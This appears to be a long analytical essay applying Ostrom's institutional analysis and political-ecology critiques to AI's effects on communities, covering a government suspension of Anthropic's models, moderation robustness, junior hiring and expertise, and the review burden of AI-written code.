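Some responses to the order protect mainly against another like it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of AI users. Such checks might let Americans keep their access under another order aimed at foreigners, but would not help if the next order covered all users.

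Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interprets the order as a message not to build one's future on US AI. A foreign community that switched to another country's AI service would depend on that country's government instead. Running its own copy of a model would avoid that dependence, but the community would have to pay for the computers and find someone to maintain them.

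### What 19 days could do to the forum

The radio forum, an invented example, can illustrate the harder test. It receives 3,000 posts a week, which would take 50 hours to check by hand at a minute each. The AI model clears 90 percent by itself, and moderators spend two minutes on each of the other 300, or 10 hours in all. If the model is unavailable for 19 days, the forum holds back new posts until a moderator has checked them.

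| Hours a week that moderators have | 10 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new posts they can check without AI | 20% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Posts waiting after 19 days | 6,514 | 5,700 | 3,257 | 0 |
| Time to clear the queue once AI returns | Never, without extra help | Nearly 4 weeks | About 4 days | None needed |

While the model works, all four versions of the forum check every post on time, so no one can tell from ordinary performance figures which of them is fragile.

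How much moderators can do depends on their practice as well as their hours. If moderators who have relied on AI for years need two minutes to check an ordinary post instead of one, they can check only as many posts in 30 hours as they used to check in 15.

Keeping 30 hours available instead of 15 takes 780 extra hours a year and leaves about 2,400 fewer posts waiting in a 19-day outage. A radio forum could reasonably decide that the extra hours aren't worth it, since most of its members can wait. A support forum for people in crisis might decide differently, because a delay would harm some of them irreversibly.

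### The case that AI makes communities more robust

Losing volunteers is a much more common shock to volunteer communities than a government order. A forum that relied entirely on two people was not very robust even before it adopted AI. If the forum's two busiest moderators quit, an AI model can cover for them the same evening, while new volunteers may need months to learn the job. Replacing a model can also be as simple as changing a setting.

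AI could strengthen monitoring too. Anderies and colleagues expect robust systems to have monitoring, penalties that start small, and quick ways to settle disputes, all of which take time that volunteers lack. Better monitoring might also help providers learn what users already know. Before the northern cod fishery collapsed, fishers warned that it was in danger, based on the size of their catches, while government scientists using highly aggregated data maintained that the catch was sustainable. A model that summarized thousands of such warnings could have made them harder to miss. But some critics argue that politicians and officials were biased in choosing which science to use, and better summaries would not have corrected that bias.

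Redundancy helps most when the backups fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two AI services is unavailable 2 percent of the time because of its own faults, and that a common cause, such as a government order covering both, disables them together a fraction *c* of the time. If their own faults are independent, the share of time with no service is

*c + (1 − c) × 0.02²*

With no common cause, this is 0.04 percent. If *c* is half a percent, it rises more than 13-fold, to about 0.54 percent. Having two American models would have protected the forum from the June order, which named only one company's products, but might not protect it from a broader one. Moderators who can still work by hand are a different kind of backup, because an order about AI would not stop them.

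A researcher could test whether AI has made a forum more or less robust by comparing the forum's performance before it adopted AI with its performance during an AI outage. A forum that falls well below its earlier level during the outage has become dependent on AI, while one that returns to roughly that level has not. Forums also grow and lose volunteers for other reasons, so the researcher would need to compare them with similar forums that never adopted AI. These would also show how often a forum without AI breaks down because its moderators quit, which is the damage that AI is supposed to prevent.

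The forum's board could collect such data without waiting for a government order, by turning the model off on randomly chosen days and recording how many posts the moderators check and how many mistakes they make. The board should keep the dates secret, because moderators who know one in advance may set aside extra time for it, and the results would then overstate how well the forum could handle a sudden withdrawal. ICLR's requirement that reviewers write an initial report without AI could serve a similar purpose if the organizers tracked the quality of those reports from year to year.

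## Mismatches of scale between institutions and AI's effects

The board of the radio forum could run such a test because it controls the website, knows its moderators and can switch the model off. Many institutions control much less of the process that harms them. For example, ICLR can limit how many papers each author submits, but universities and companies decide how much a long list of papers helps someone get a job.

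### Spatial, temporal and functional mismatch

A *scale mismatch* is a difference in area, timing or function between an institution and the process it has to govern. The idea comes from research on natural resources, so the AI examples below are extrapolations.

A mismatch is spatial if the institution covers a different area from the process. *A mechanistic framework for social–ecological mismatches* (Cumming, 2022) gives the example of a fence that interrupts an ecological process. A fence across an animal migration route would do this. Similarly, a town council that invites comments on building plans might receive thousands written by AI agents for people on other continents. The council has no power over those people, but it can decide to count only comments from confirmed residents. A local body can cope with a spatial mismatch fairly well if it controls access to the scarce resource,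 in this case its officials' time. It can do much less about false claims that circulate on websites elsewhere.

A temporal mismatch occurs when an institution operates on a different timescale from what it governs. Oaks and elephants breed slowly and need consistent policies for decades, as the SARAS Institute (2020) points out, but electoral terms last five or six years. AI can harm a resource faster than a group can revise its rules. The harm can also appear so slowly that a manager who saves money by delegating to AI this year may have retired by the time it is visible.

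In a functional mismatch, the institution deals with a different problem from the one that causes the harm. *“Generality of mis-fit”?* (Keskitalo, Horstkotte et al., 2016) describes reindeer herding in northern Sweden, where the animals prefer forest more than 80 years old, partly for its lichen. Foresters manage the same land for timber, and in Norrbotten county 73 percent of forest stands are younger than 70 years. Every stand could be well managed for timber while the herders lose their winter pasture. The case also involves a spatial mismatch, because a typical stand covers 5 hectares, while a typical area that reindeer prefer covers 2,197.

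Job applications could suffer from a functional mismatch too. Applicants use AI to write better letters, and employers use it to read them faster. As a result, employers may no longer learn anything about applicants from their letters, and no institution is responsible for keeping the letters informative.

*Institutional fit*, or how well rules suit both the resource and the people they govern, is a broader idea than scale. Cumming notes that a community conservation project may share its proceeds unfairly, which is poor fit but not necessarily a problem of scale. Similarly, a conference's ban on using AI to polish reviews could cover the right people at the right time and still suit reviewers badly if many of them write in a second language.

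A difference in scale does not always do harm. Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, compared 10,030 permissions in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park with the reefs, islands and other features they covered. A typical reef or island covered 0.41 square kilometers, while even the smaller group of permissions typically covered 16.5 square kilometers. The park is well managed by most accounts, and the larger area seems useful. A researcher who needs one kind of sponge can get permission to search several reefs and stop at the first one that has it. Cumming and Dobbs add that the same flexibility could allow overuse.

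Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006) reserve the term "scale mismatch" for cases in which the alignment of environmental and social scales disrupts the system, makes it inefficient or loses an important part of it. Mismatches are therefore harmful by definition, so someone who wants to know whether AI's global reach harms local institutions has to measure the difference in scale and the damage separately.

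### How firms could run down a profession's expertise

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) applies Ostrom's work to a possible temporal mismatch. The resource is a profession's pool of people who know their field well enough to work without AI and notice when its output is plausible but wrong. Firms replenish the pool by hiring juniors, who learn by doing routine work under supervision. If AI does that work, a firm can cut junior posts, keep the whole saving, and later hire experienced people other firms trained. If most firms do the same, too few people learn the job.

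The same result could also come about without showing up in employment figures, because juniors who keep their jobs may produce good work with AI but skip the struggle through which people learn. Lovett cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance on a task but gave them no advantage once they worked alone. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists who had adopted AI detection became less accurate without it. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, however, doctors made better diagnoses when the workflow required them to engage with the AI's reasoning, so the effect depends on how people use the tool.

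Firms rarely trained juniors for the good of the profession. They needed someone to do the routine work, and experts were a by-product. Lovett calls this "accidental alignment". AI removes the need for juniors to do this work, which had served in place of a rule, just as it removes the effort that once limited submissions to software projects.

A simple inequality, which is not Lovett's, captures the firm's choice. A firm hires a trainee if

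*v + r · G > c*

where *v* is the value of the trainee's work during training, *r* is the chance that the trainee stays, *G* is the later gain to whichever firm employs the resulting expert, and *c* is the cost of pay and supervision. Suppose *c* is 100, *G* is 100 and *r* is 30 percent. If the trainee's work is worth 80, the firm expects 110 and hires. If AI cuts the value of that work to 40, the firm expects only 70 and doesn't hire, even though the industry as a whole would gain 140 for a cost of 100.

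AI could also raise *v* by making juniors more productive, or lower *c* by helping to teach them. If AI reduces the need for experts so much that *G* falls to 50, training returns only 90 for a cost of 100, and the industry loses nothing by stopping. Lovett acknowledges that the argument assumes AI will continue to need human oversight in work where errors matter. Given how fast AI is improving, this is a big assumption for a forecast to 2045.

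### What studies of junior hiring found

Lovett's main evidence about employment is an earlier version of a study of American payroll records. It found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations, meaning those with the most tasks that AI could do. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), extends the data to June 2026. It found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with young workers' employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist workers.

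The gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, as measured by the newer method. The 16 percent figure comes from a different method, so comparing it with the 19 percent figure does not show how much the gap grew.

Lovett reads too much into the 16 percent relative decline, writing that it "represents positions that simply no longer exist". A relative decline can come partly from growth elsewhere. In the latest data, employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others, which gives a relative gap of 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The 11 percent fall matters more for the future supply of experts than the relative gap does.

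Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Other studies disagree about the cause:

- **Timing.** According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), entry-level employment in exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.
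- **Interest rates.** Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used US Census Bureau data and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed industries over ten quarters. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy, but not the rapid fall in hiring. An analysis of Swedish data in ProMarket similarly blames interest rates for the overall fall in job postings, but concludes that AI is changing who gets hired.
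- **Earlier recessions.** Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with other industries. The relative decline was about 16 percent in the recent period, against 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after that of 2008–2009, when generative AI did not exist. But employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell in those recessions, and this time it apparently did not.
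- **Ageing out of the group.** *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes an argument that a general hiring slowdown may explain part of the decline. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group every year by getting older, so a freeze that applies to all ages shrinks this group fastest.

Lovett's mechanism implies that firms that adopt AI will cut junior posts. Studies of individual firms test this most directly, but their results conflict. Meng and Chen cite research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring in adopting firms, but also a study by Baird and colleagues that linked adoption of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark with official records and found that early-career jobs had declined in exposed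 occupations, but that adopting firms were not driving the decline. The records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common.

The evidence that fewer young Americans are entering jobs exposed to AI is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is much weaker. Whatever the cause, a profession that hires fewer trainees will have fewer experts later. If high interest rates are responsible, though, hiring should recover when they fall, without any new institution.

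### Why a shortage would appear late

Today's experienced workers trained 5 to 20 years ago. Lovett therefore expects cuts that began in 2023 to reduce the supply of experts between 2030 and 2045.

A hypothetical profession illustrates the problem. Its firms hire 1,000 juniors a year, who become experts after 10 years and retire 30 years later, so it has 30,000 experts. The firms then cut hiring to 800 a year, notice a shortage 15 years later, and immediately return to 1,000.

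| Years after the cut | Experts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | None |
| 15, when firms restore hiring | 29,000 | 3% |
| 25 | 27,000 | 10% |
| 40 | 27,000 | 10% |
| 55 | 30,000 | None |

The shortage triples after firms have fixed its cause. Firms could end it by year 40 by hiring 1,200 juniors a year for 15 years, if there were enough experts to supervise them. Ostrom found that users tend to organize once they notice scarcity, but in this profession they would do so a decade late.

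The profession would do better to watch the number of trainees, which changes immediately. Lovett proposes tracking entry-level hiring and how well each generation of workers performs without AI. Researchers could also check whether the hiring slumps after 2001 and 2008 later left some exposed occupations short of experienced workers, as they should have if missing a few years of trainees harms a profession.

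### Polycentric governance and its conditions

Ostrom's school usually answers problems of scale with *polycentric governance*, in which many independent decision-making centers adjust to one another under shared general rules. The centers can be governments, companies, associations or groups of users, and their territories can overlap. Lovett suggests, as hypotheses to test, that professional associations try different ways of protecting training and copy what works, while employers set aside some practice without AI and governments subsidize training.

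Having many organizations is not enough. McGinnis quotes three conditions from Vincent Ostrom on which the efficiency of a polycentric system depends:

1. Different units of government match the scales at which different public goods have their effects.
2. The units cooperate on joint activities that benefit them all.
3. Other arrangements exist for resolving conflicts among them.

The first condition poses a problem for proposals to fix mismatch through polycentric governance, because it requires some units to already match the scale of the effects they govern. The approach can help people coordinate existing bodies or create a missing one, but calling an arrangement polycentric does not create that body.

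Keskitalo and colleagues also report criticism of the assumption that independent units will adjust to one another. Some units may leave the work to others, hide information, or serve their own officials, and groups without time or money may lose out. Keskitalo and colleagues suspect that some misfit is normal and that people should learn to manage it. Cumming is more hopeful about polycentric governance but says people still lack the basic knowledge to design it for several scales. In Australia, for instance, a 1999 law on clearing vegetation may have unintentionally caused a wave of deforestation.

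### A test on software engineering

Software engineering is a hard case for polycentric governance because people can do the job without a license, and Lovett considers professional associations in technology less developed than those in medicine or law. McGinnis's concept of adjacent action situations, in which the outcomes of one situation set conditions in another, can at least show where decisions about training occur. The network below is only an illustration.

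| Situation | Who decides | What it passes on to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Employers | How many juniors get supervised practice |
| Daily work | Juniors and supervisors | Whether juniors try a problem before asking AI |
| Teaching | Universities | What new graduates can do unaided |
| Product design | AI companies | Whether a tool explains its work or just finishes the task |
| Purchasing | Clients | Whether firms can charge more for expert checking |

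Nobody in this network is responsible for how many experts will exist in fifteen years. The diagram helps locate that gap, but drawing it gives no one the authority or incentive to fill it.

The case also fits Vincent Ostrom's conditions poorly. Engineers move between employers and countries, so no existing body matches the scale of the effect. Large employers could agree to hire one junior for every few seniors, but any firm that broke the agreement would save money and could still recruit the other firms' trainees. If the employers disagreed about whether a post really involved training, they would have no obvious place to settle the dispute.

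Some of Ostrom's followers give government a larger role. In *The State-reinforced self-governance framework*, DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah (2025) argue that governments can help groups govern themselves by giving them legal powers, duties and money. They build on a study of Japan, where several levels of government enabled farmers to run their own irrigation systems. Earlier work on six American river basins found that failures to adapt were associated with laws that left important groups without enough authority, responsibility or resources.

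In software engineering, a government could authorize an association to collect a levy from every firm that employs experienced engineers and pay the money to firms that train juniors. In the earlier example, a firm expected 70 from a trainee who cost 100, so a payment of more than 30 would make hiring worthwhile. Firms that recruit experienced engineers without training any would also pay the levy.

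This scheme seems workable within one country, but firms might relabel ordinary jobs as training or collect money for trainees they would have hired anyway. They could also move work abroad to avoid the levy, so the spatial mismatch would remain. Because the evidence on causes is still so mixed, a government might reasonably begin by funding better data on junior hiring, which would be useful even if AI turned out not to be responsible.

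### What digital systems add

Researchers on fisheries and climate had already met many of these difficulties. Fishing boats can empty one ground and sail to the next. Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so no country can protect its climate alone, and the warming outlasts the governments that allowed it. Cumming observes that global trade can supply a region through a drought but also makes people less aware of damage in the places that supply them. Similarly, a firm that recruits trained experts may not notice that its suppliers have stopped training people.

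A bigger difference from fishing is that agents can be copied at almost no cost. A second trawler costs roughly as much as the first, which slows the growth of a fleet, whereas a person can start a hundred more agents in minutes and pay only for the computing. Ecologists also study things that copy themselves, and Cumming lists invasive species and disease among the changes that can happen faster than managers can respond. But agents can arrive everywhere on the same day, while a species has to spread from somewhere and survive local conditions, which may give people further away some warning.

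A model update can also change the behavior of agents in thousands of communities at once. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, similarly disrupts distant fisheries in the same year, but a company decides when to release a model update. Simultaneous change weakens one advantage of polycentric governance, that independent units are unlikely to fail together. It may do less harm to another advantage, that units can learn from one another's rules. If an update leads agents to flood a hundred similar software projects with patches, and the projects that cap submissions cope better, the others have good evidence that caps help.

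Updates are also easier to reverse than biological invasions. A company can restore the previous version within hours if someone notices the damage and persuades the company to act. It cannot do the same for a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

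## Power and the critique from political ecology

Volunteers who review code for a small project rarely have the influence to get a company to withdraw a harmful update. Critics of IAD argue that the framework handles such inequalities of power poorly. Many of them draw on *political ecology*, which studies how power shapes people's relations with their environment.

### What the critics say IAD leaves out

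In a typical IAD study, participants who dislike an outcome negotiate new rules. The critics accept that people do this, but argue that much has been decided before the negotiation begins. By the time villagers meet to discuss a forest, someone has chosen the agenda and officials have decided whose knowledge to trust. Earlier wars, laws and purchases have made some villagers landowners and others laborers.

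Whaley (2018), in *The Critical Institutional Analysis and Development (CIAD) Framework*, asks analysts to look for visible, hidden and invisible power. In a forest village, visible power might be a guard's authority to issue fines. Hidden power might be a chairman's habit of keeping grazing rights off the agenda. Invisible power works through ideas. Herders who have often been told that grazing is backward may never ask to graze, and a researcher who studied only the village's disputes would overlook this.

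Political ecologists disagree about where power comes from, as Bennett, Acton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Embracing conceptual diversity to integrate power and institutional analysis*. Some look to fairly stable structures such as class and markets. In their classic account, landowners push peasants onto poor land, the peasants have to overwork it, and society suffers from the damage. Others distrust fixed categories like class and study how labels and ideas shape what people think and do.

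In *Power and Political Institutions*, the political scientist Terry Moe makes a related complaint about rational choice theories of political institutions in general. He argues that they are really theories of cooperation, because they explain institutions by what people gain from agreeing. But a tenant may agree to a landlord's water rules only because the landlord would otherwise evict him. The tenant is better off than if he were evicted, but explaining the agreement by that gain leaves out the most important fact about it, which is the landlord's power to evict him.

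Scholars in Ostrom's tradition concede much of this critique. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, regret that colleagues tend to focus on problem-solving and to overlook or downplay how much the most powerful people determine policy. Epstein, Villamayor-Tomas and Schoon, in *Institutional analysis*, add that several attempts to hand resources to local people failed because powerful actors used their knowledge and authority to keep control.

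### Clement's politicised IAD and land reform in Vietnam

In 2010 Floriane Clement proposed a "politicised" IAD that adds two factors. The *political-economic context* covers who holds wealth and authority and what they want. *Discourses* are shared ways of describing the world that make some policies seem sensible and others unthinkable.

*Conceptualising context in institutional reforms of land and natural resource management* (Clement and Amezaga, 2013) applies this version to the mountains of northern Vietnam. Its evidence includes interviews with 80 farmers in three villages, 21 government officials in four provinces and 36 people involved in national policy.

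Many farmers in the region practiced shifting cultivation, farming a plot for a while and then leaving it fallow to recover. In the 1990s the government began allocating forestry land to individual households, expecting farming to become more productive. The reform largely ended shifting cultivation, but several studies found that it made food shortages worse. Shorter fallows exhausted the soil, and some farmers had to abandon plots that had been their main source of cash. Officials favored households that could afford to plant trees, so better-off families received much of the land. Crop yields rose in some villages that resisted the reform.

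Ordinary IAD explains much of this failure. Individual plots were poorly suited to steep, infertile slopes, and the new titles clashed with collective grazing rules and local customs. But Communist Party leaders had already recognized in 1989 that mountain policies failed because they copied lowland models and ignored local conditions. The poor fit between rules and local conditions does not explain why the government repeated the mistake.

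Clement and Amezaga attribute it to both interests and ideas. The government wanted to control border areas and the ethnic minorities who lived there, and most of its forestry subsidies supported state bodies. As for ideas, a 1995 World Bank report called shifting cultivation the most extensive cause of barren land, and the 1993 land law classed land with no apparent productive use, such as fallow fields, as "unused". Some farmers came to believe this account and, when asked about the reform, blamed villagers for having "too much destroyed the mountains".

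The evidence that interests drove policy seems stronger than the evidence that ideas did. By the mid-2000s, official language had shifted to praising community forest management. Yet communities and other organizations had received less than 7 percent of the forestry land by 2010, and the 2003 land law did not let communities lease or mortgage theirs. One official preferred allocating land to communities because "we only discuss with the head of the village". If discourse had been driving policy, the new discourse should have changed more than this. Clement and Amezaga could reply that it was too vague to change much, since it praised community management as traditional without giving villagers a reason to expect more say.

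### Kashwan on cooperation among unequal people

In *Integrating power in institutional analysis*, Kashwan (2016) asks why studies of social dilemmas keep finding more cooperation than theory predicts, even though power is often very unequal and many scholars regard institutions as products of power. Kashwan looks for an answer in the incentives and imperatives that individuals face. The analysis therefore stays close to Ostrom's, since it still explains outcomes by what particular people have reason to do.

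Measuring cooperation alone can mislead. Suppose each small farmer in a village gains 2 from a repaired canal but spends 3 on the repair. A large landowner, who gains far more, threatens to withhold seasonal work worth 5 from anyone who stays away. A farmer who turns up loses 1 overall, while one who stays away loses 3 even if the others repair the canal, so everybody turns up. A researcher who recorded only attendance would find perfect cooperation and miss the threat behind it.

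Kashwan also wrote a chapter with Robert Holahan on REDD+, an international program to reduce deforestation. Its main actors are United Nations agencies and community forestry organizations. Cole and McGinnis, who include the chapter in their volume, report that the program has not fully involved local people at every stage. By the logic of the canal example, a community's consent to such a program would be poor evidence that the community had much say in its design.

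### Cleaver's borrowed customs and Whaley's critical IAD

Frances Cleaver, a development scholar, argues that people mostly piece institutions together from customs, relationships and beliefs they already have, often without thinking about it, rather than design them deliberately. She calls this *bricolage*, a French word for making do with whatever is at hand.

Cleaver studied a well in Eguqeni, a village in western Zimbabwe, and Whaley retells the case. People in the district had lived through guerrilla war, forced migration, government repression and repeated drought, and cared deeply about including everyone and avoiding conflict. At the nearby Shangani River, they already had unwritten habits of sharing water, keeping it clean for drinking and balancing household needs against farming. They carried many of these habits to the well.

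The well also had an official committee, which applied its rules when they helped. People negotiated what they paid by citing a disability, the hardship of raising children alone or kinship with the headman. This flexibility protected a poor single mother but could also favor the headman's relatives.

Whaley bases a new version of the framework on this kind of research. It keeps Clement's two additions, adds social attributes such as gender, class and caste, and replaces several of Ostrom's terms.

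| Ostrom's IAD | Whaley's version | What the change brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowledge | Understanding and belief |
| Control | Capability | Skills, and the ability to make use of rules and resources |
| Costs and benefits | Values | Principles as well as payoffs |
| Action situation | Social situation | Everyday practices and emotions |

Researchers using Whaley's version of IAD go to weddings, funerals and pubs, where people may settle what counts as acceptable behavior long before a committee meets. But Whaley drops the game theory behind IAD, and so loses the exact predictions that Ostrom's laboratory experiments could prove wrong.

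Whaley goes too far in claiming that the original IAD could never have uncovered the moral outlook behind the villagers' rules. A villager who asks to pay less because of a disability is citing a rule-in-use, and a patient researcher using IAD could have recorded it and asked where it came from. But the framework would not have prompted the researcher to ask about the war.

### Whether recording power explains it

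Defenders of IAD can reply that it has always been able to represent power. Ostrom's definition of an action situation includes people dominating and fighting one another as well as trading and solving problems. An analyst can use position rules to record that one person is a landlord and another a tenant, aggregation rules to record whose consent a decision needs, and payoff rules to record who keeps the harvest. Ostrom's 2005 book defines a participant's power in a situation as the range of outcomes at stake multiplied by the participant's control over them.

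They can also reply that IAD lets an analyst trace inequality to its source. Cole and McGinnis point out that every part of an action situation, including who holds which position, results from decisions in other situations. An analyst can therefore study how the landlord acquired the land, then how the law that allowed it came about. Ostrom warned her students to find out which people and organizations made a policy rather than attribute it to "the State". Some writing about power would benefit from this advice, because it describes "capitalism" or "discourse" as acting without identifying who did what.

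These replies show that IAD can record power, but recording power does not explain it. A rule that requires the landlord's consent describes an inequality without explaining why the tenants put up with it. Tracing decisions backward explains more with each step, but Cole and McGinnis concede that the network of situations can overwhelm an analyst. Tracing also fails when nobody made a decision, for example if the herders never asked to graze and so nobody refused them.

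No evidence could count against an explanation based on invisible power if the researcher treats both silence and protest as proof of domination. A fair test would compare similar villages whose herders had heard different things about grazing.

Researchers are now trying to combine the two approaches. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Commons*, call for more work on power and equity. Schwindenhammer, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Making Power More Explicit in the IADF*, reviewed theories of power, drew practical research questions from them and matched each to an element of IAD. This seems more useful than adding a single box labeled "power", because power can work through a fine, a missing agenda item or a belief, and an analyst has to look for different evidence of each.

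### Who pays for checking AI-written code

None of these scholars was writing about AI delegation, but their questions about who bears the burdens apply to it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, from October 2026, reports a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. The researchers emailed people active in open-source projects, including reviewers from projects known to receive AI-written submissions, and recruited others through LinkedIn. About 78 percent of respondents had reviewed at least ten submissions they believed AI had largely written.

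| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| More submissions to review since AI-written ones became common | 77.8% |
| A moderate or significant increase | 57.7% |
| Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers are a major problem | 25.9% |
| They require tests to pass before they review AI-written code | 66.5% |
| They put off or skip AI-written submissions with vague, generic descriptions | 64.9% |
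| They apply the same entry criteria regardless of authorship | 19.2% |

Respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. In all eight categories, they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones. The gap was widest for refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), where 52.3 percent were likely to accept a person's work and 19.7 percent an AI's. These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

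The researchers use the term *reviewability debt* for the work that falls on reviewers when a submission arrives without a clear reason, good evidence or someone to maintain the code. Of 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 43 percent described strain or frustration at such work. One respondent objected to a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

The survey did not measure anyone's hours, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. However, the paper also cites behavioral evidence consistent with the survey's findings. In a study by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on code written by people.

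Suppose AI cuts the time to prepare a patch from two hours to ten minutes but raises the review time from 40 minutes to an hour. Contributors and reviewers together would save 90 minutes per patch, but reviewers would spend 20 minutes more.

| Change in hours over 100 patches | Contributors | Maintainers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors submit at once | 183 saved | 33 added | 150 saved |
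| Contributors first spend 20 minutes on checks that remove the extra review | 150 saved | No change | 150 saved |

Both arrangements save the same total, but maintainers lose only under the first. An IAD analyst would notice this, because one of Ostrom's criteria is whether the people who benefit also bear the burden. The analyst might suggest requiring the checks. A power analyst would also ask why contributors can leave the checking to someone else, and why so much of that work is unpaid. The second question predates AI, because companies have long built products on code that volunteers maintain.

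Reviewers also have power, because they decide whose work gets attention and newcomers have little say in the criteria. The survey suggests that most reviewers try to use this power fairly. 55.6 percent would ask a newcomer who seems to have dropped off AI-written code to demonstrate understanding before review, and only 12.6 percent would close submissions that looked like unmodified AI output. But reviewers may describe themselves as more patient than they are. The paper cites research by Afroz and colleagues on 294 repositories, where the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was about 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been.

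Discourse analysis could help here as well. Words such as "slop" may lead reviewers to dismiss careful newcomers along with careless ones, much as calling farming backward hid farmers' reasons for leaving land fallow. The survey's own questions used the phrase "low-effort", and the researchers acknowledge that such wording may have influenced the answers. Talk of productivity can mislead in the opposite direction if it counts the patches people produce but ignores the hours others spend reading them.

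### Model developers as powerful outsiders

Companies that develop AI models affect both contributors and maintainers but usually belong to neither group. A company decides what its agent does before submitting a patch, how much each attempt costs the user, and whether submitting is the easiest next step. Project members did not elect the company and cannot remove it.

Ostrom's definition of power helps explain why this influence is easy to underestimate. A maintainer has nearly complete control over whether to accept a patch, but little depends on one patch, while a developer has little control over any particular patch but affects millions of them. Suppose a new default setting adds five minutes to the review of each of two million submissions a month. Reviewers together lose about 167,000 hours a month, but a project that receives 40 of those submissions loses only three hours and 20 minutes,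 too little to make its maintainers campaign against the change.

Agent developers face some limits because their customers want projects to accept their patches. A developer whose agent produces untested code with vague descriptions may lose business to one with a better agent. But the customer is usually the contributor or the contributor's employer, not the maintainer. If another attempt takes only a few minutes, a customer may prefer an agent that submits ten patches and gets two accepted to one that submits a single good patch.

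*Who Pays the Review Cost?* recommends that coding agents supply evidence along with their code, including a summary of what the AI generated, records of the tests and a statement of who will maintain the change. The paper's own findings are a reason for caution, however, because AI can now give anybody the kind of fluent description that used to suggest the contributor understood the change. A statement of responsibility that an agent fills in automatically would soon be just as uninformative. Tests that a maintainer can rerun would keep more of their value.

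There is much less evidence on who profits than on who does the checking, because the survey covers reviewers, not companies' accounts. An AI company might earn money from each patch, or lose money on it to attract customers. Contributors, their employers and everyone who uses the improved software may also gain. A study of profits would need data on who paid for the agent, who was paid to review and which companies later used the code.

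### What each analysis would miss alone

An IAD analyst studying a software project flooded with contributions would list contributors and maintainers as participants, but might list the AI agent under biophysical conditions, along with the time a review takes. This would be a serious mistake because it would treat a company's decisions as facts of nature. The analyst could correct it by adding the company's product meetings as an adjacent action situation, but the IAD diagram does not require this.

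A plain analysis could also overlook remedies that nobody has proposed. None of the countermeasures Hora and colleagues found in open-source policies charges anyone, including AI companies, for review. Maintainers may have considered such a charge and found it impractical, or they may never have realized they could ask for one. Researchers could find out by interviewing maintainers, since a list of existing rules doesn't show why a rule is absent.

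Suppose a power analysis concluded that AI companies should help to pay for review. The conclusion would identify who ought to contribute without showing how the payments could work, and most of the remaining questions are ones that IAD was built to ask:

- Who counts as a reviewer, and who decides?
- How would a project prove which company's agent had written a patch?
- Would payment for each review encourage hasty reviews?
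- Who could make a company pay if it refused?

The last question may lead to the constitutional level, because a project has no authority over the company. A large foundation that represents many projects might negotiate a voluntary payment, but it could end up speaking mainly for its biggest members. Small projects would then depend on two powerful outsiders, the company and the foundation.

Researchers could also measure how much influence a developer has. If a company gave a new version of its agent to a random half of its users, researchers could compare how long reviewers in the same projects spent on submissions from each half. Both groups would face the same project rules, so a clear difference would show that the company's decision had changed the reviewers' workload. But only the company would know which users had the new version, so the researchers would need its permission to find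 out.

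## Coding many cases to compare them

An experiment inside an AI company needs the company's permission, but anyone can compare projects that already have different rules. Commons researchers have made such comparisons since the 1980s by *coding* case studies, which means turning written descriptions into standard answers that fit in a spreadsheet. A village may do well because of good rules, a rich forest or luck, and researchers have a better chance of telling these apart if they compare fifty villages instead of studying one. However, coding discards much of the detail that made each study convincing.

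### From a case study to a row of data

Researchers first decide what counts as one case, because a village with two forests could be one case or two. They then write a codebook, which lists the questions and explains how to answer them. For example, the question "Do the guards answer to the users?" needs guidance for a village where the chief appoints the guard but anyone can complain. At least two people code each text without conferring, and the researchers measure how well the coders agree. Finally, they compare the coded rules with the coded outcomes.

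Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two coders each find a disclosure rule in 90 percent of policies. Even if they answered at random at that rate, they would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statistics such as kappa correct for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. If the coders agree on 91 percent of policies, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

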